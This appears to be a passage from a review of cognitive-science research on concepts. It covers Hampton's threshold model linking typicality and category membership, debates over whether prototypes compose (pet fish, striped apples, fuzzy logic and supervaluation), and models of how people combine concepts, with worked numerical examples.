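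In *A probabilistic threshold model*, Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010) report that 52 per cent of people said a parachute is a vehicle, and 30 per cent gave a different answer when asked again. Its average typicality was 4.38 out of 10. Everyone said a car is a vehicle, no one said an apartment is, and no one changed their answer about either.

We can use the parachute to separate two sources of disagreement. If every student had been equally undecided and had answered "yes" with a probability of 0.52 each time, about half would have changed their answer (2 × 0.52 × 0.48 ≈ 0.50), while none would have changed if every student had held a fixed view. In fact, 30 per cent changed, which suggests that the students differed from one another in lasting ways and that at least some of them were also unsure. Differences in how people define a vehicle would not explain why the same person gives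 two answers.

In 1996, Hampton and Danièle Dubois found that people given a detailed scenario before classifying borderline items disagreed just as much, and were just as inconsistent, as people given no scenario. The study tested whether people disagree and are inconsistent because the question is too vague without a context, since a parachute might count as a vehicle for some purposes and not for others.

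Hampton reports a 2012 experiment in which people answered no more consistently when asked whether an item was clearly a member of a category than when asked simply whether it was a member. This counts against another suggestion, that people are sure which items are clear members and waver only about a distinct group of borderline ones. With general-knowledge statements, the same method did make answers more consistent by letting people separate what they were sure of from what they were not.

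### The threshold model

In 1997 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued that typicality and membership must reflect different mental processes. Robins and penguins are both clearly birds, so they have the same degree of membership, but robins are more typical. Hampton replied that both measures could still depend on one underlying quantity. For example, a teacher can use the same marks to rank students and to decide who passes, and two students may both pass easily although one has a much higher mark.

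In his threshold model, judgments of typicality and membership both depend on how similar an item is to the mental representation of the category. He says it makes little difference to the argument whether that representation is a prototype or a set of exemplars. Typicality rises steadily with similarity. An item counts as a member if its similarity passes a threshold, which varies from person to person and from one occasion to another. As similarity increases, the proportion of people who say the item is a member therefore stays near zero, then climbs and levels off near one.

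The 1998 paper tested this on McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, using 482 items in 17 categories. Hampton first adjusted the typicality ratings, because some lists contained more non-members than others. He then fitted the equation

z = −2.91 + 0.57 × typicality

where z is converted into a probability by the bell-shaped normal distribution. The equation gives these chances that someone will accept an item as a member:

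| Adjusted typicality | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.00 |

Membership increases greatly as typicality rises from 5 to 7, but it has almost no room to increase once typicality is above 9. A robin and a penguin can therefore be equally certain members and still differ in typicality.

The predicted probabilities correlated with the actual ones at 0.93, partly because the lists included easy items, such as a car as an animal. Among the 324 items that between 5 and 95 per cent of people accepted, the correlation was 0.85. It varied between categories, from 0.68 for fish and animals to 0.98 for birds.

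A curve based on averages cannot show that each person follows the model. Verheyen and colleagues therefore wrote a version for individuals, borrowed from a statistical model of exam performance. If β is an item's similarity to the category and θ is a person's threshold, the probability that the person accepts the item is

P(yes) = exp(α(β − θ)) ÷ (1 + exp(α(β − θ)))

where α sets how steeply the curve rises for that category. Suppose α is 1. If an item is one unit above someone's threshold, the person accepts it with probability 0.73 and has a 39 per cent chance of giving different answers on two occasions. At four units above, the chance of different answers falls to about 4 per cent. Wavering about parachutes but not cars then needs no change in the threshold, because each decision involves some chance.

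### Whales, seahorses and other exceptions

If typicality and membership both depend on the same similarity, a more typical item should never be less likely to count as a member. But Hampton found that 36 items, 7.5 per cent of the total, were well away from the curve. These included the whale, porpoises and seals, which were more typical of fish than their low rate of acceptance would predict. People accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit more often than their typicality suggested.

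The seahorse, which Hampton later cited as the reverse case among fish, is not one of the 36, although the lamprey is. The 1998 data also include answers from 20 more students, who classified the items and could say that something was a member "only technically speaking", or that technically it was not one. Some students said the seahorse was only technically a fish, and others said that technically it was not one. Students also split this way over tadpoles, sharks, lampreys and stingrays. They may have thought that biology settles the matter but not known how.

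The students' answers also explained some of the other exceptions. Fever was more typical of diseases than its rate of acceptance would predict, perhaps because it is a symptom that people associate with disease. Some artefacts were accepted less often than their typicality would predict because they fitted another category better. Stoves and refrigerators, for example, were accepted as furniture less often than expected, possibly because people think of them as appliances. But the second group's yes-or-no answers still predicted some of the variation that typicality and the other explanations left unexplained, so the account is incomplete.

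A single concept could underlie both judgements if people weight its features differently for each. Hampton points out that it sounds odd to ask how typical Sydney is as an American city, because the question assumes that Sydney is one. Someone who tries to answer will compare it with typical American cities and ignore its location. Similarly, having a horse for a mother matters a great deal to whether an animal is a horse, but does not make it a more typical one. When people rate how typical whales are as fish, they may therefore concentrate on shape and habitat, which distinguish typical fish from unusual ones, and neglect the features that separate fish from mammals. Hampton calls this explanation speculative. It also makes the similarity account harder to refute, because a researcher who can choose new weights for each task can fit almost any result.

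In 1989, Lance Rips looked for clearer exceptions by asking people to imagine a round object midway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Across a set of such pairs, 63 per cent put the object in the category that varies more in size, such as pizzas, but 69 per cent said it was more similar to the other category, such as quarters. The threshold model can explain this if counting as a quarter requires much more similarity than counting as a pizza. Later researchers found the effect only when participants thought aloud.

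Another of his experiments is harder to explain. It used a story in which hazardous chemicals turn a bird-like creature into an insect-like one. People judged the result more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. When the change was a normal part of growing up, they judged the young creature more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. How people classified the creature depended on what caused the change, so a fixed threshold for each category can't explain the results. Hampton criticises details of the experiment, but accepts that imaginary cases like this may break the usual link between typicality and membership.

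Even so, people don't always put origins before appearance. Hampton told participants about an animal whose parents were both zebras but which, after a special diet, looked and behaved exactly like a horse. Only a third said it was really a zebra.

### The argument from even numbers

In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman argued that typicality cannot show that a concept is a prototype. Most adults know that a whole number is even if it divides by two without a remainder, yet people rate some even numbers as better examples than others. Someone who thinks 4 is a better even number than 106 still knows that both are equally even. If people can give graded ratings for a concept with a strict definition, then graded ratings for fruit do not show that people represent fruit by a prototype, or that fruit has no definition.

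Concepts outside mathematics can also have both a definition and typical examples. A typical grandmother might have white hair and bake cookies, but to be a grandmother a woman only has to be the mother of a parent. Hampton, who defends prototype theory, agrees that a definition does not rule out typicality. He says that some cases of a crime are more typical than others, even when the law defines the crime.

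This is compatible with a theory in which concepts have two parts, a definition that determines membership and a separate set of characteristic features that makes some members more typical. Edward Smith, Edward Shoben and Lance Rips had proposed something similar in 1974, using birds as their example. If every concept worked this way, we could learn nothing from typicality about what makes something a member.

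The argument shows that typicality ratings are not enough to infer that people represent a concept by a prototype. Response times are not enough either, since people could recognise a typical member quickly and still rely on a definition in doubtful cases. But the argument does not show that furniture or vehicles have definitions. People do change their minds from one month to the next about whether a parachute is a vehicle. They might misjudge a long number through carelessness, but they would not change their considered opinion about whether 106 is even.

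A supporter of definitions could plausibly say that people know some definitions only partly and defer to experts for the rest, as with whales, which biologists can classify. This defense doesn't work for bookends, because no expert can discover whether they are furniture.

The relation between typicality and membership is further evidence against a two-part theory of everyday categories. Every even number is certainly a member of its category, however typical it is. But in Hampton's 17 categories, typicality predicted membership well, even among borderline items. A single scale of similarity explains this directly, while a two-part theory must also explain why characteristic features correlate so closely with defining ones.

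Birds have a clear biological boundary, yet the threshold curve fits them better than almost any other category. Feathers, wings and beaks occur together so regularly that a definition and a prototype pick out nearly the same animals, with few cases in between. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about birds. It is stronger evidence about furniture or vehicles, which have many doubtful cases that people waver over.

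People's beliefs about their own concepts do not settle the question either. People who rate robins as better examples of birds than ostriches may also say that being a bird is all or nothing. But Armstrong and her colleagues themselves found that people are too ready to believe that ordinary category words have clear definitions. Fixed definitions look unlikely for furniture and vehicles, but even there the typicality data do not show whether people store a prototype, a set of exemplars or both. Rosch did not claim that they could, and wrote that her principles of categorization concerned how categories form in a culture and were not a model of how adults process them.

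## Compositionality and the argument that prototypes lack it

Words such as "furniture" and "bird" name simple concepts. People can also think about striped apples, pet fish and skilful surgeons without learning a separate concept for every phrase. Most philosophers and linguists think people build complex concepts from simpler ones. Since 1981, critics of prototype theory have argued that the simpler concepts cannot be prototypes, because prototypes do not combine in the right way.

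### The principle and the reasons for believing it

According to the principle of compositionality, the meanings of an expression's parts and the way those parts combine completely determine the meaning of the whole. Hampton and Jönsson (2012), in *Typicality and Compositionality*, give the example of "John loves spinach". Its meaning depends on its three words, their order as subject, verb and object, and nothing else. For two expressions A and B that a grammatical rule joins together,

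meaning of A + B = f(meaning of A, meaning of B)

where f is an operation that belongs to that rule. If we replace A with an expression that means the same, the meaning of the whole cannot change, because f receives the same inputs.

The meaning of a phrase depends on how its parts combine. In *Critical typicality*, Winter compares "expensive laptops and cars", where the cars may or may not be expensive, with "laptops and expensive cars", where they must be. In "expensive laptops in cars", "expensive" describes only the laptops.

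Philosophers often call compositionality Frege's principle, although Frege never explicitly stated it. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, credit Frege's former student Rudolf Carnap with the first explicit statement. They also distinguish the claim that a language's meanings are compositional from the psychological claim that people work out the meanings of phrases from their parts. A language might have a compositional description that none of its speakers uses. The debate about prototypes depends on the psychological claim.

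One reason to believe this is productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of new expressions. Someone who understands a sentence can still understand it when "and" and another clause are added, and so on with further clauses until the sentence is too long to remember. If people work out the meaning of the whole from its parts, they can do this with a finite vocabulary.

The other reason is systematicity. Del Pinal, in *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts*, points out that anyone who understands "purple apple" and "red ball" can also understand "red apple" and "purple ball". If people learned phrases one at a time, it would be a coincidence that everyone who understood the first pair also understood the second.

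The philosopher Gareth Evans described a way to test for compositional understanding. Suppose a toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised what each of the 100 sentences means. Both speakers use those sentences in the same way. But if we teach them a new name in one sentence, only the speaker who knows the rule will understand sentences that combine that name with the other nine predicates. Researchers now test neural networks in a similar way.

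Gilbert Ryle rejected the principle of compositionality because he thought that a word's meaning lies in its use, which varies too much with context for the word to contribute the same thing to every sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language*, some philosophers have argued that the principle does not substantively restrict theories of meaning. They have a point if f can be any function, because in a language where no two expressions mean the same, even a table that lists the meaning of every phrase separately would satisfy the equation.

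Del Pinal therefore sets two stricter conditions for prototypes. Every feature in a phrase's prototype must come from the prototype of one of the phrase's parts, and the same operation must apply to all phrases of the same grammatical type.

### How adjectives combine with nouns

Formal semantics, which describes meaning with the tools of mathematical logic, sorts adjectives by what follows from a phrase that contains them.

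| Type | What the phrase applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intersective | Everything that fits both the adjective and the noun | "Red apple" |
| Subsective | Some of the things that fit the noun, selected by a standard that depends on the noun | "Skilful surgeon" |
| Privative | Only things that do not fit the noun | "Fake gun" |

If a red apple is also a present, it is a red present. But if a skilful surgeon also plays the violin, it doesn't follow that she is a skilful violinist. "Expensive" works like "skilful", since a laptop could be expensive at the same price as a car that isn't. Del Pinal also mentions modal adjectives such as "former", since a former president need not be a president now.

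All of these adjectives can be compositional. The meaning of "skilful" could be an operation that takes the meaning of "surgeon" and gives the set of people who are skilful as surgeons. With an intersective adjective, the extension of the phrase is the overlap of two sets, but compositionality doesn't require this.

The borders between the types are not sharp. "Red" is a standard example of an intersective adjective, but Winter cites evidence that people accept gingery hues as red much more readily for hair than for cars. Even so, the debate about prototypes has focused on intersective phrases, because they should be the easiest to explain.

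Privative adjectives such as "fake" are a problem for every theory, but Del Pinal argues that they support prototypes. A fake gun usually looks like a gun but does not fire. To understand the phrase, a person needs to know how guns look and what they do. A prototype contains this kind of information, unlike a bare set of guns.

### The minimum rule and its counterexamples

In 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith examined whether prototype theory could explain complex concepts with the help of fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh had introduced in 1965. In this theory, an item belongs to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. If an item belongs to A to degree a and to B to degree b, then:

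- it is "not A" to degree 1 − a
- it is "A and B" to the smaller of a and b
- it is "A or B" to the larger of a and b.

An apple with bold stripes is clearly striped, but few apples look like it, so it might be striped to degree 0.9 and an apple to degree 0.6. The minimum rule takes the smaller degree, making it a striped apple to degree 0.6, and bolder stripes could not raise that figure. Yet it is an excellent example of a striped apple, and a better example of a striped apple than of an apple. Some versions of fuzzy logic multiply the degrees instead, which gives an even lower figure, 0.54.

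The rules also give wrong answers for contradictions and tautologies. If an odd-looking fruit is "an apple" to degree 0.4, it is "not an apple" to degree 0.6. The minimum rule then makes it "an apple that is not an apple" to degree 0.4, when the answer should be 0 because nothing can be both. The fruit also "either is or is not an apple" only to degree 0.6, when the answer should be 1.

Osherson and Smith argued in 1982 that no rule, the minimum included, can work for combined concepts if it uses only the degree to which an object belongs to each component concept. Their example was a figure halfway between a circle and a square. Suppose it is a circle to degree 0.5, a square to degree 0.5 and round to degree 0.7. The rule would have to combine 0.7 and 0.5 for both "round circle" and "round square", so it would give both phrases the same result. But the figure is a much better round square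 than round circle.

This rules out what Hampton and Jönsson call the extensional route, which calculates an item's typicality in the combined concept from its typicality in each part, but not the intensional route, in which people first merge the contents of the two concepts and then compare the item with the result. "Round" adds nothing to "circle", but merging the features of "round" and "square" produces something like a square with rounded sides, which the figure matches well.

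Osherson and Smith concluded that typicality needs the intensional route but that membership should follow logic, so that a creature is a pet fish only if it is both a pet and a fish. In 1997 they used the same kind of example to argue that typicality has no upper limit. A perfect apple that is also perfectly red matches "red apple" even better than it matches "apple". If it is also round and shiny, it matches "round shiny red apple" better still, and one can always add more adjectives. Degrees of membership stop at 1, so they inferred that typicality and membership must differ.

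Hampton replies that the example compares one object with a series of different concepts. Each of those concepts could still have an object that is as typical of it as possible. There may be no concept that fits a particular apple perfectly, because people could always describe the apple in more detail.

### Supervaluations and rescaling

Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, replace fuzzy logic with supervaluation theory, in which a vague word such as "apple" can be made precise in many ways. Each way draws a sharp line through the doubtful cases but leaves the clear cases as they are. A sentence is true if it is true wherever we draw the line, and the degree to which something is an apple can be the proportion of lines that place it among the apples.

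Suppose there are ten equally good places to draw the line between apples and other things, and the odd-looking fruit counts as an apple for four of them. It is then an apple to degree 0.4. This method correctly gives degree 0 to "an apple that is not an apple", because the fruit is never on both sides of a line, and degree 1 to "either is or is not an apple", because it is always on one side or the other.

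A drawback of supervaluation is that "it is an apple or it isn't" can be true when neither half is true. Some people also worry that sentences with no truth value threaten classical logic. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argue that if this is a real problem, supervaluation does not solve it.

Supervaluation does not remove the limit on striped apples either. Any way of making the words precise that counts something as a striped apple also counts it as an apple, so its degree for "striped apple" still can't be higher than its degree for "apple". The halfway figure raises a similar problem. Every circle is round wherever we draw the lines, so the figure is a round circle to the same degree as it is a circle, 0.5. It can't be a round square to a degree higher than 0.5, so the theory never ranks "round square" first, although people do.

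Kamp and Partee therefore also distinguish typicality from membership. On their view, the striped apple is certainly an apple, so its degree of membership in "apple" is 1, and the 0.6 measured only how typical it was. No degree of membership can exceed 1, so the limit no longer causes a problem. But this means that similarity to the prototype does not directly determine whether something is an apple.

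They also propose to adjust an adjective to the noun it modifies. An apple's stripes may look faint beside a zebra's and still be bold for an apple. A simple way to do this is to stretch the adjective's scale so that it runs from 0 to 1 within the noun's range:

adjusted degree = (degree − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

where "lowest" and "highest" are the lowest and highest degrees that the adjective reaches among things the noun applies to. Suppose redness among apples runs from 0.2 to 0.8. An apple that is red to degree 0.65 then becomes red for an apple to degree (0.65 − 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.75. One at 0.35 falls to 0.25, and the reddest apple goes up to 1 even if a fire engine is much redder.

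Rescaling also ranks the halfway figure correctly. The figure is about as round as a square can be, but less round than almost any circle.

*104 prototypes and compositionality* (2008) objects that the adjustment depends on facts about the world. How red fire engines usually are depends on how people paint them, which is not part of the concept of red or of a fire engine. A defender of prototypes could reply that the prototype of a fire engine includes its usual colour. This is plausible, but the prototype of an apple may not include how boldly apples can be striped.

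The same source argues that people can't choose the right range until they understand the phrase's structure. This objection seems less serious, because compositionality allows a phrase's meaning to depend on how its parts combine. A listener can tell from the grammar that "striped" modifies "apple" before knowing what a typical striped apple looks like.

### The pet fish argument

Kamp and Partee hoped that prototypes would find a place within a richer compositional theory. Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The red Herring and the pet fish*, reply that prototypes fail even in the simplest cases. Their argument, which they apply to exemplars as well, has this form:

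1. People can form endlessly many new thoughts, and these thoughts are systematically related.
2. This is possible only if concepts compose.
3. Prototypes do not compose.
4. So concepts are not prototypes.

They give two kinds of evidence that prototypes do not compose. The first is that many complex concepts have no prototype. They say there is no stereotypical example of something that isn't a cat, or of something that is pink if it's square, yet people understand both phrases.

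The other evidence comes from pet fish. A goldfish is a rather poor example of a pet and of a fish, but a good example of a pet fish. Fodor and Lepore conclude that an item's similarity to the prototype of a phrase does not vary systematically with its similarity to the prototypes of its parts. They say in *The red Herring and the pet fish* that concepts almost certainly do not consist of statistical information about their members.

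### Do prototypes compose?

The goldfish pattern alone does not show that prototypes cannot compose. Del Pinal describes a model that Smith, Osherson and two colleagues published in 1988, in which an adjective changes one part of the noun's prototype. To form "purple apple", a person replaces the colour in the apple prototype with purple, gives colour more weight and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose the prototype of an apple is red, round and sweet, with each feature worth one point. A purple fruit that is round and sweet scores two out of three as an apple. In the prototype of a purple apple, the colour is purple and worth two points, so the same fruit scores four out of four. The fruit is therefore a better example of a purple apple than of an apple. This result follows from only the two concepts and a general rule, so the model satisfies both of Del Pinal's conditions.

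Features that come from neither part are harder to explain. Pet fish typically live in tanks, but pets and fish in general do not. People could have learned this by seeing pet fish, but they also infer similar features from phrases they have never heard. In a 2000 study, people said that an "arctic bicycle" would have spiked tyres, which they did not list as typical of bicycles or of arctic things. Most people would probably think a neon-green carrot was inedible, although they eat neon-green sweets.

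Hampton and Jönsson accept that most combinations of prototypes are not compositional in the strict sense. Del Pinal disagrees, arguing that prototypes contain information about what things are for and where they come from, as well as the average appearance of a category's members. In his account, context can affect which of this information a person selects for each word, but the combination then follows strict rules, and general beliefs have no further influence.

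On this view, the spiked tyres would have to come from information already stored with "bicycle" and "arctic", such as what tyres do and how icy the Arctic is. That is possible, but the more a word's prototype contains, the harder it is to distinguish from general knowledge. The claim that prototypes compose would then be much weaker than it first appeared.

Hampton and Jönsson also reply to the argument from missing prototypes. A prototype does not have to match any actual example, so "not a cat" could use the prototype of a cat in reverse, with the least cat-like things as the best examples. A mathematical theorem does seem a better example of "not a cat" than a dog does. Phrases like this can also acquire typical features in context, for instance when someone wants a pet that is not a cat.

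Hampton and Jönsson are less worried about "pink if it's square", since no one is likely to need that concept. But people can still understand the phrase, and Fodor and Lepore's argument is about what people can understand, so it doesn't matter how rarely they use the ability. Hampton and Jönsson add that psychologists never claimed that every concept is a prototype. This is a better reply, but it means that something other than a prototype explains how people understand at least some phrases.

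### Do concepts have to compose?

Hampton and Jönsson's main response is to weaken the principle. They propose that the content of a complex concept is determined by the meanings of its parts, the way the parts combine and general knowledge. They argue that this is enough for productivity, which needs only rules that people can reapply to the results. People can extend "apartment dog" to "apartment dog coat" and then to "apartment dog coat cleaner", even if they use what they know about dogs and coats at every step.

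They also think systematicity has limits that prototypes explain better. "Mary loves ice cream" is easy to understand, but "Ice cream loves Mary" is not, and "prime cow" is much stranger than "brown cow". We would expect the difference between the two sentences if the concept of love includes information about what sorts of things can love. Fodor's own theory does not explain it, because he holds that concepts are atoms with no internal structure. A defender of Fodor could answer that we understand "Ice cream loves Mary" easily enough, and that we know it is absurd because we know what it would mean for it to be true.

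A theory that lets general knowledge influence every combination also risks explaining any result after the fact. Hampton and Jönsson recognise this danger but say their models still make testable predictions. For example, if one property is more true of a noun than a second property is, it tends to remain more true when an adjective modifies the noun.

Communication is a further difficulty. Two people may disagree about whether pet fish usually live in tanks or ponds. If general knowledge is part of the meaning of "pet fish", they mean different things by it, although they may agree about exactly which animals are pet fish. It seems more natural to say that they share a concept and have different beliefs about the animals it applies to.

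### A prototype as one part of a concept

If concepts compose and prototypes do not, then a concept is not the same thing as a prototype, but a prototype could still be part of a concept. Del Pinal says that most current prototype theorists no longer think concepts consist only of prototypes.

If concepts have two parts, the parts that determine membership could combine by overlap, so that a pet fish is anything that is both a pet and a fish. People could then use their general knowledge to work out what a typical pet fish is like. On this view, the meaning of a phrase need not be the same kind of thing as the meaning of a word, and "isn't a cat" needs no prototype.

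Fodor and Lepore could accept much of this, since they need not deny that people have prototypes. They could say that the concept is the part that composes and that the prototype is a set of beliefs associated with it. Whether the prototype belongs to the concept is then partly a matter of terminology.

A more substantial problem is identifying the other part. For "even number" it could be the definition, but "furniture" has no agreed definition. An atom that stands for furniture would combine easily with other atoms, but it would not explain why people count chairs as furniture and hesitate over bookends.

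Hampton and Jönsson suggest that people may have only one kind of concept but two ways of combining concepts. They can keep two prototypes separate and ask whether an item is similar enough to each, or they can merge the prototypes and make a single comparison. Keeping them separate follows logic and is compositional, even though each prototype is vague. It may explain why people accept "this is a flug that is also a loki, so it is a flug" without knowing what "flug" or "loki" means.

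Prototypes can therefore determine membership in a complex category without breaking the principle, provided that people keep the prototypes separate. But someone who always did so would never deny that a lift is a vehicle while accepting it as a machine that is also a vehicle. Merging the prototypes allows this, because a lift's strong resemblance to a typical machine can make up for its weaker resemblance to a typical vehicle.

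## How people judge combined concepts

Over several decades, Hampton asked people whether things belonged to combined categories, such as machines that are also vehicles, and compared their answers with judgements about the simple categories. The answers often broke the rules of logic. The table gives three results that Hampton reports. The last column gives the highest figure for the combined question consistent with the answers to the simple one.

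| Item | Simple question | Combined question | Logical maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | A vehicle: 54% | A machine that is also a vehicle: 82% | 54% |
| Desk lamp | Furniture: 80% | A household appliance that is not furniture: 74% | 20% |
| Mushroom | A vegetable: 10%; a fruit: 0% | Either a fruit or a vegetable: 50% | 10% |

Different groups answered the simple and combined questions about the lift and the desk lamp, so these figures don't show that any one person was inconsistent. But Hampton and Jönsson report that overextension, the pattern in the lift figures, also appeared when the same participants judged the simple categories and the combination.

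The wording doesn't seem to cause the overextension. Hampton chose "that is also" to make it clear that he meant things in both categories, and Gert Storms and his colleagues found just as much overextension with other phrasings. Overextension also occurs beyond broad categories such as vehicles, for example when people judge cartoon faces by how happy and how intelligent they look. Negative phrases, such as "sports that are not games", produce larger effects.

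In two experiments on concepts joined by "or", such as "fruits or vegetables" and "pets or farmyard animals", Hampton found that people make two kinds of error. They accept some items too readily, such as mushrooms as "fruits or vegetables". They accept other items not readily enough, and are less willing to say that something is an A or a B than that it is an A.

### Changing one attribute of the noun

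*Combining Prototypes* (Smith, Osherson and colleagues, 1988) gives the full version of the selective modification model, which forms "purple apple" by changing only the colour in the apple prototype. In this model, a prototype consists of attributes, such as colour, and their possible values, such as red and green. Each value has a number of "votes", which depends on how common and how noticeable it is. Each attribute has a weight, called its diagnosticity, for how well it distinguishes the category from others.

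They illustrate the model with these figures for the prototype of an apple and for one particular red apple:

| Attribute | Weight | Votes in the prototype | Votes for the red apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | Red 25, green 5 | Red 30 |
| Shape | 0.5 | Round 15, other 5 | Round 20 |
| Texture | 0.25 | Smooth 25, rough 5 | Smooth 30 |

To find how typical the fruit is, we take the votes it shares with the prototype on each attribute, subtract the votes that only one of them has, and multiply by the attribute's weight:

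similarity = sum of weight × (shared votes − votes only in the prototype − votes only in the item)

For colour this gives 1 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 15. Shape adds 0.5 × (15 − 5 − 5) = 2.5 and texture adds 0.25 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 3.75, so the fruit scores 21.25 as an apple.

The adjective "red" moves all 30 colour votes in the prototype to red and raises the weight of colour, which Smith and colleagues double for this example. Colour now contributes 2 × 30 = 60 and the other attributes contribute the same as before, so the same fruit scores 66.25 as a red apple.

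A brown apple of the same shape and texture scores −53.75 as an apple, because its colour doesn't match at all, but 66.25 as a brown apple. Its score rises by 120 points, compared with 45 for the red apple. This agrees with an earlier finding by Smith and Osherson that the gain in typicality is greater when the adjective names an unusual value.

To test the model, Smith and colleagues asked 60 students to list the properties of fruits or vegetables, and used the number of mentions as votes. Another 30 students then rated how typical each item was of "fruit", "vegetable" and eight combinations, such as "red vegetable". Tomatoes scored 6.4 out of 10 as vegetables and 8.5 as red vegetables. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.88 for the four vegetable combinations. They were poor for "white fruit" and "long fruit", but few of the fruits were white or long, and the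 ones students rated whitest (coconut, apple and pear) are white only on the inside. In two more experiments, which used only "red" and "round", the correlations for combinations averaged 0.94 and 0.81.

Some of this success comes from fitting the model to the data. The researchers chose four numbers, including the factor by which an adjective raises an attribute's weight, to make the correlations as high as possible. Their estimates of that factor ranged from 2.7 to 8.5.

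They also extended the model to adverbs. "Very" multiplies the votes for red by a number above 1, "slightly" by a number between 0 and 1, and "non-" by zero or a negative number. The multiplier for "non-" explains why lemons score 0.3 as a red fruit and 9.4 as a non-red fruit. The predictions became less accurate as phrases grew longer. For vegetables described as red or round, the correlation was 0.90 with no adverb, 0.73 with one and 0.59 with two, as in "very slightly red vegetable".

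The assumption that an adjective changes only one attribute is probably too strong. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, found that people consider small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. "Wooden" therefore seems to change the expected size as well as the material. Smith and colleagues reply that people may be remembering wooden spoons they have seen, in which case the result would reveal little about how they combine concepts. But they accept that a brown apple is probably also more shrivelled and less sweet than a red one, and suggest that people might make such adjustments in a later step.

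### Pooling the features of both concepts

Selective modification treats the noun as the basis and the adjective as a change to it. This is less suitable for "pet fish" or "a sport that is also a game", where both parts are rich concepts. It also predicts only typicality, so it doesn't explain why people accept a lift as a machine that is also a vehicle. Hampton's composite prototype model deals with both typicality and membership. Jönsson and Hampton (2007), in *On prototypes as defaults*, describe it in six steps:

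1. Pool the features of both concepts.
2. Keep any feature that is necessary for either concept as necessary for the combination.
3. Give every other feature the average of its weights in the two concepts, counting zero where a concept lacks it.
4. Drop features whose average weight is low.
5. Check that the remaining features are consistent, using general knowledge, and remove or add features where this makes the whole more coherent.
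6. Add features of any remembered examples of the combination.

The next table applies these steps to "pet fish". The features are mostly Hampton's, but the weights, out of 10, are invented. Step 4 drops any feature whose average is below 2.

| Feature | Pet | Fish | Pet fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has gills | 0 | 10 | Necessary, so stays at 10 |
| Has an owner | 10 | 0 | Necessary, so stays at 10 |
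| Needs to be fed | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Swims in water | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Cold and slimy | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Warm and cuddly | 8 | 0 | 4, then removed because it conflicts with "cold and slimy" |
| Lives in rivers or the sea | 0 | 6 | 3, then removed because it conflicts with having an owner |
| Eaten with chips | 0 | 3 | 1.5, so dropped |
| Lives in a tank | – | – | Added from memory, with a weight of 5 |

A goldfish in a tank matches 18 of the 26 points for a pet (69 per cent) and 26 of the 35 for a fish (74 per cent), but all 37 for a pet fish. The model can therefore produce the pattern that critics of prototypes have used against them. According to Hampton and Jönsson, Storms and his colleagues tested the guppy, the traditional example in this debate, and did not find the expected pattern, though plenty of other items do show it.

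Pooling also explains overextension. Suppose something is an A if it has at least two of three features, and a B if it has at least two of three others. The pooled prototype has all six features, and an item needs four of them to count as both an A and a B. An item with all three A features and one B feature meets this threshold, although it is not a B.

People respect some limits when they combine the features of two concepts. Hampton and Jönsson report that when people rated a feature as necessary or impossible for one of the concepts, they generally gave it the same rating for the combination. The one exception was that people said it was impossible for birds to talk but possible for pet birds.

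### Weights and word order

Hampton's equations for membership are not simple weighted sums of membership in the two parts. They also include the product of the two, and so have this form:

C = w₀ + w₁A + w₂B + w₃AB

A and B are an item's membership ratings in the two categories, and C is its rating in the combination. Ratings are positive for members, negative for non-members and 0 for borderline cases. The four w's are estimated from the ratings. Hampton and Jönsson report that equations with a product term predicted 90 to 95 per cent of the variance in C.

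The product matters because, with a weighted sum alone, a sufficiently typical machine would count as a machine that is also a vehicle, however little it resembled a vehicle. If w₃ is positive, the product lowers the score of an item that is clearly in one category and clearly outside the other, because the product is negative for such an item. A good fit to ratings shows that overextension is systematic, but it doesn't show that anyone does this calculation. A weighted average alone predicts the importance of features fairly accurately, except for necessary or impossible features, conflicting features, and features that come from experience.

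In "a machine that is also a vehicle", people give more weight to the qualifier, "vehicle", than to the first noun, "machine". Suppose, leaving out the product of the two scores, that the qualifier has a weight of 0.6 and the first noun 0.4, and that a lift scores 2 as a machine and −0.5 as a vehicle. As a machine that is also a vehicle, it scores 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. As a vehicle that is also a machine, it scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0. Logically, the two phrases cover the same things, but people should be more likely to accept the lift under the second.

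Apart from this effect of position, one concept in a pair tends to have more weight than the other. Research by Storms and his colleagues suggests that the smaller category may dominate. Another possibility is that the more coherent category does. A 2006 study found that people expect someone who belongs to two social categories to have the properties of the more coherent one.

Word order makes a much greater difference when two nouns stand side by side. A dog house is a building and a house dog is an animal, yet pooling the features of "dog" and "house" would give the same set for both. In English the second noun usually says what kind of thing the phrase refers to, and the first modifies it, but the listener has to work out how. An apartment dog lives in an apartment, while a shark lawyer is probably a lawyer who is aggressive like a shark.

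Gregory Murphy and Edward Wisniewski each developed a model for such phrases in which background knowledge guides the combination early on. These models cover many more phrases than Hampton's or Smith's, but they are harder to test precisely because researchers must first specify what the listener knows.

### Properties that neither part has

Psychologists call properties of a combined concept "emergent" when neither part has them, such as the spiked tyres of an arctic bicycle. Living in cages is an emergent property of pet birds. People may remember it from pet shops, or work it out because an uncaged bird would soon fly away. The composite model allows for both reasoning (step 5) and memory (step 6). But it can't predict which properties will emerge unless we know what a person has seen and believes, so its account of emergent properties is the least testable part of the model.

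Researchers have studied when emergent properties come to mind. In 1992, Ken Springer and Gregory Murphy found that people confirmed "boiled celery is soft" faster than "boiled celery is green", although celery itself is green and the softness comes only from the combination. This suggested that people combine the concepts without consulting the noun's prototype and work out the properties afterwards.

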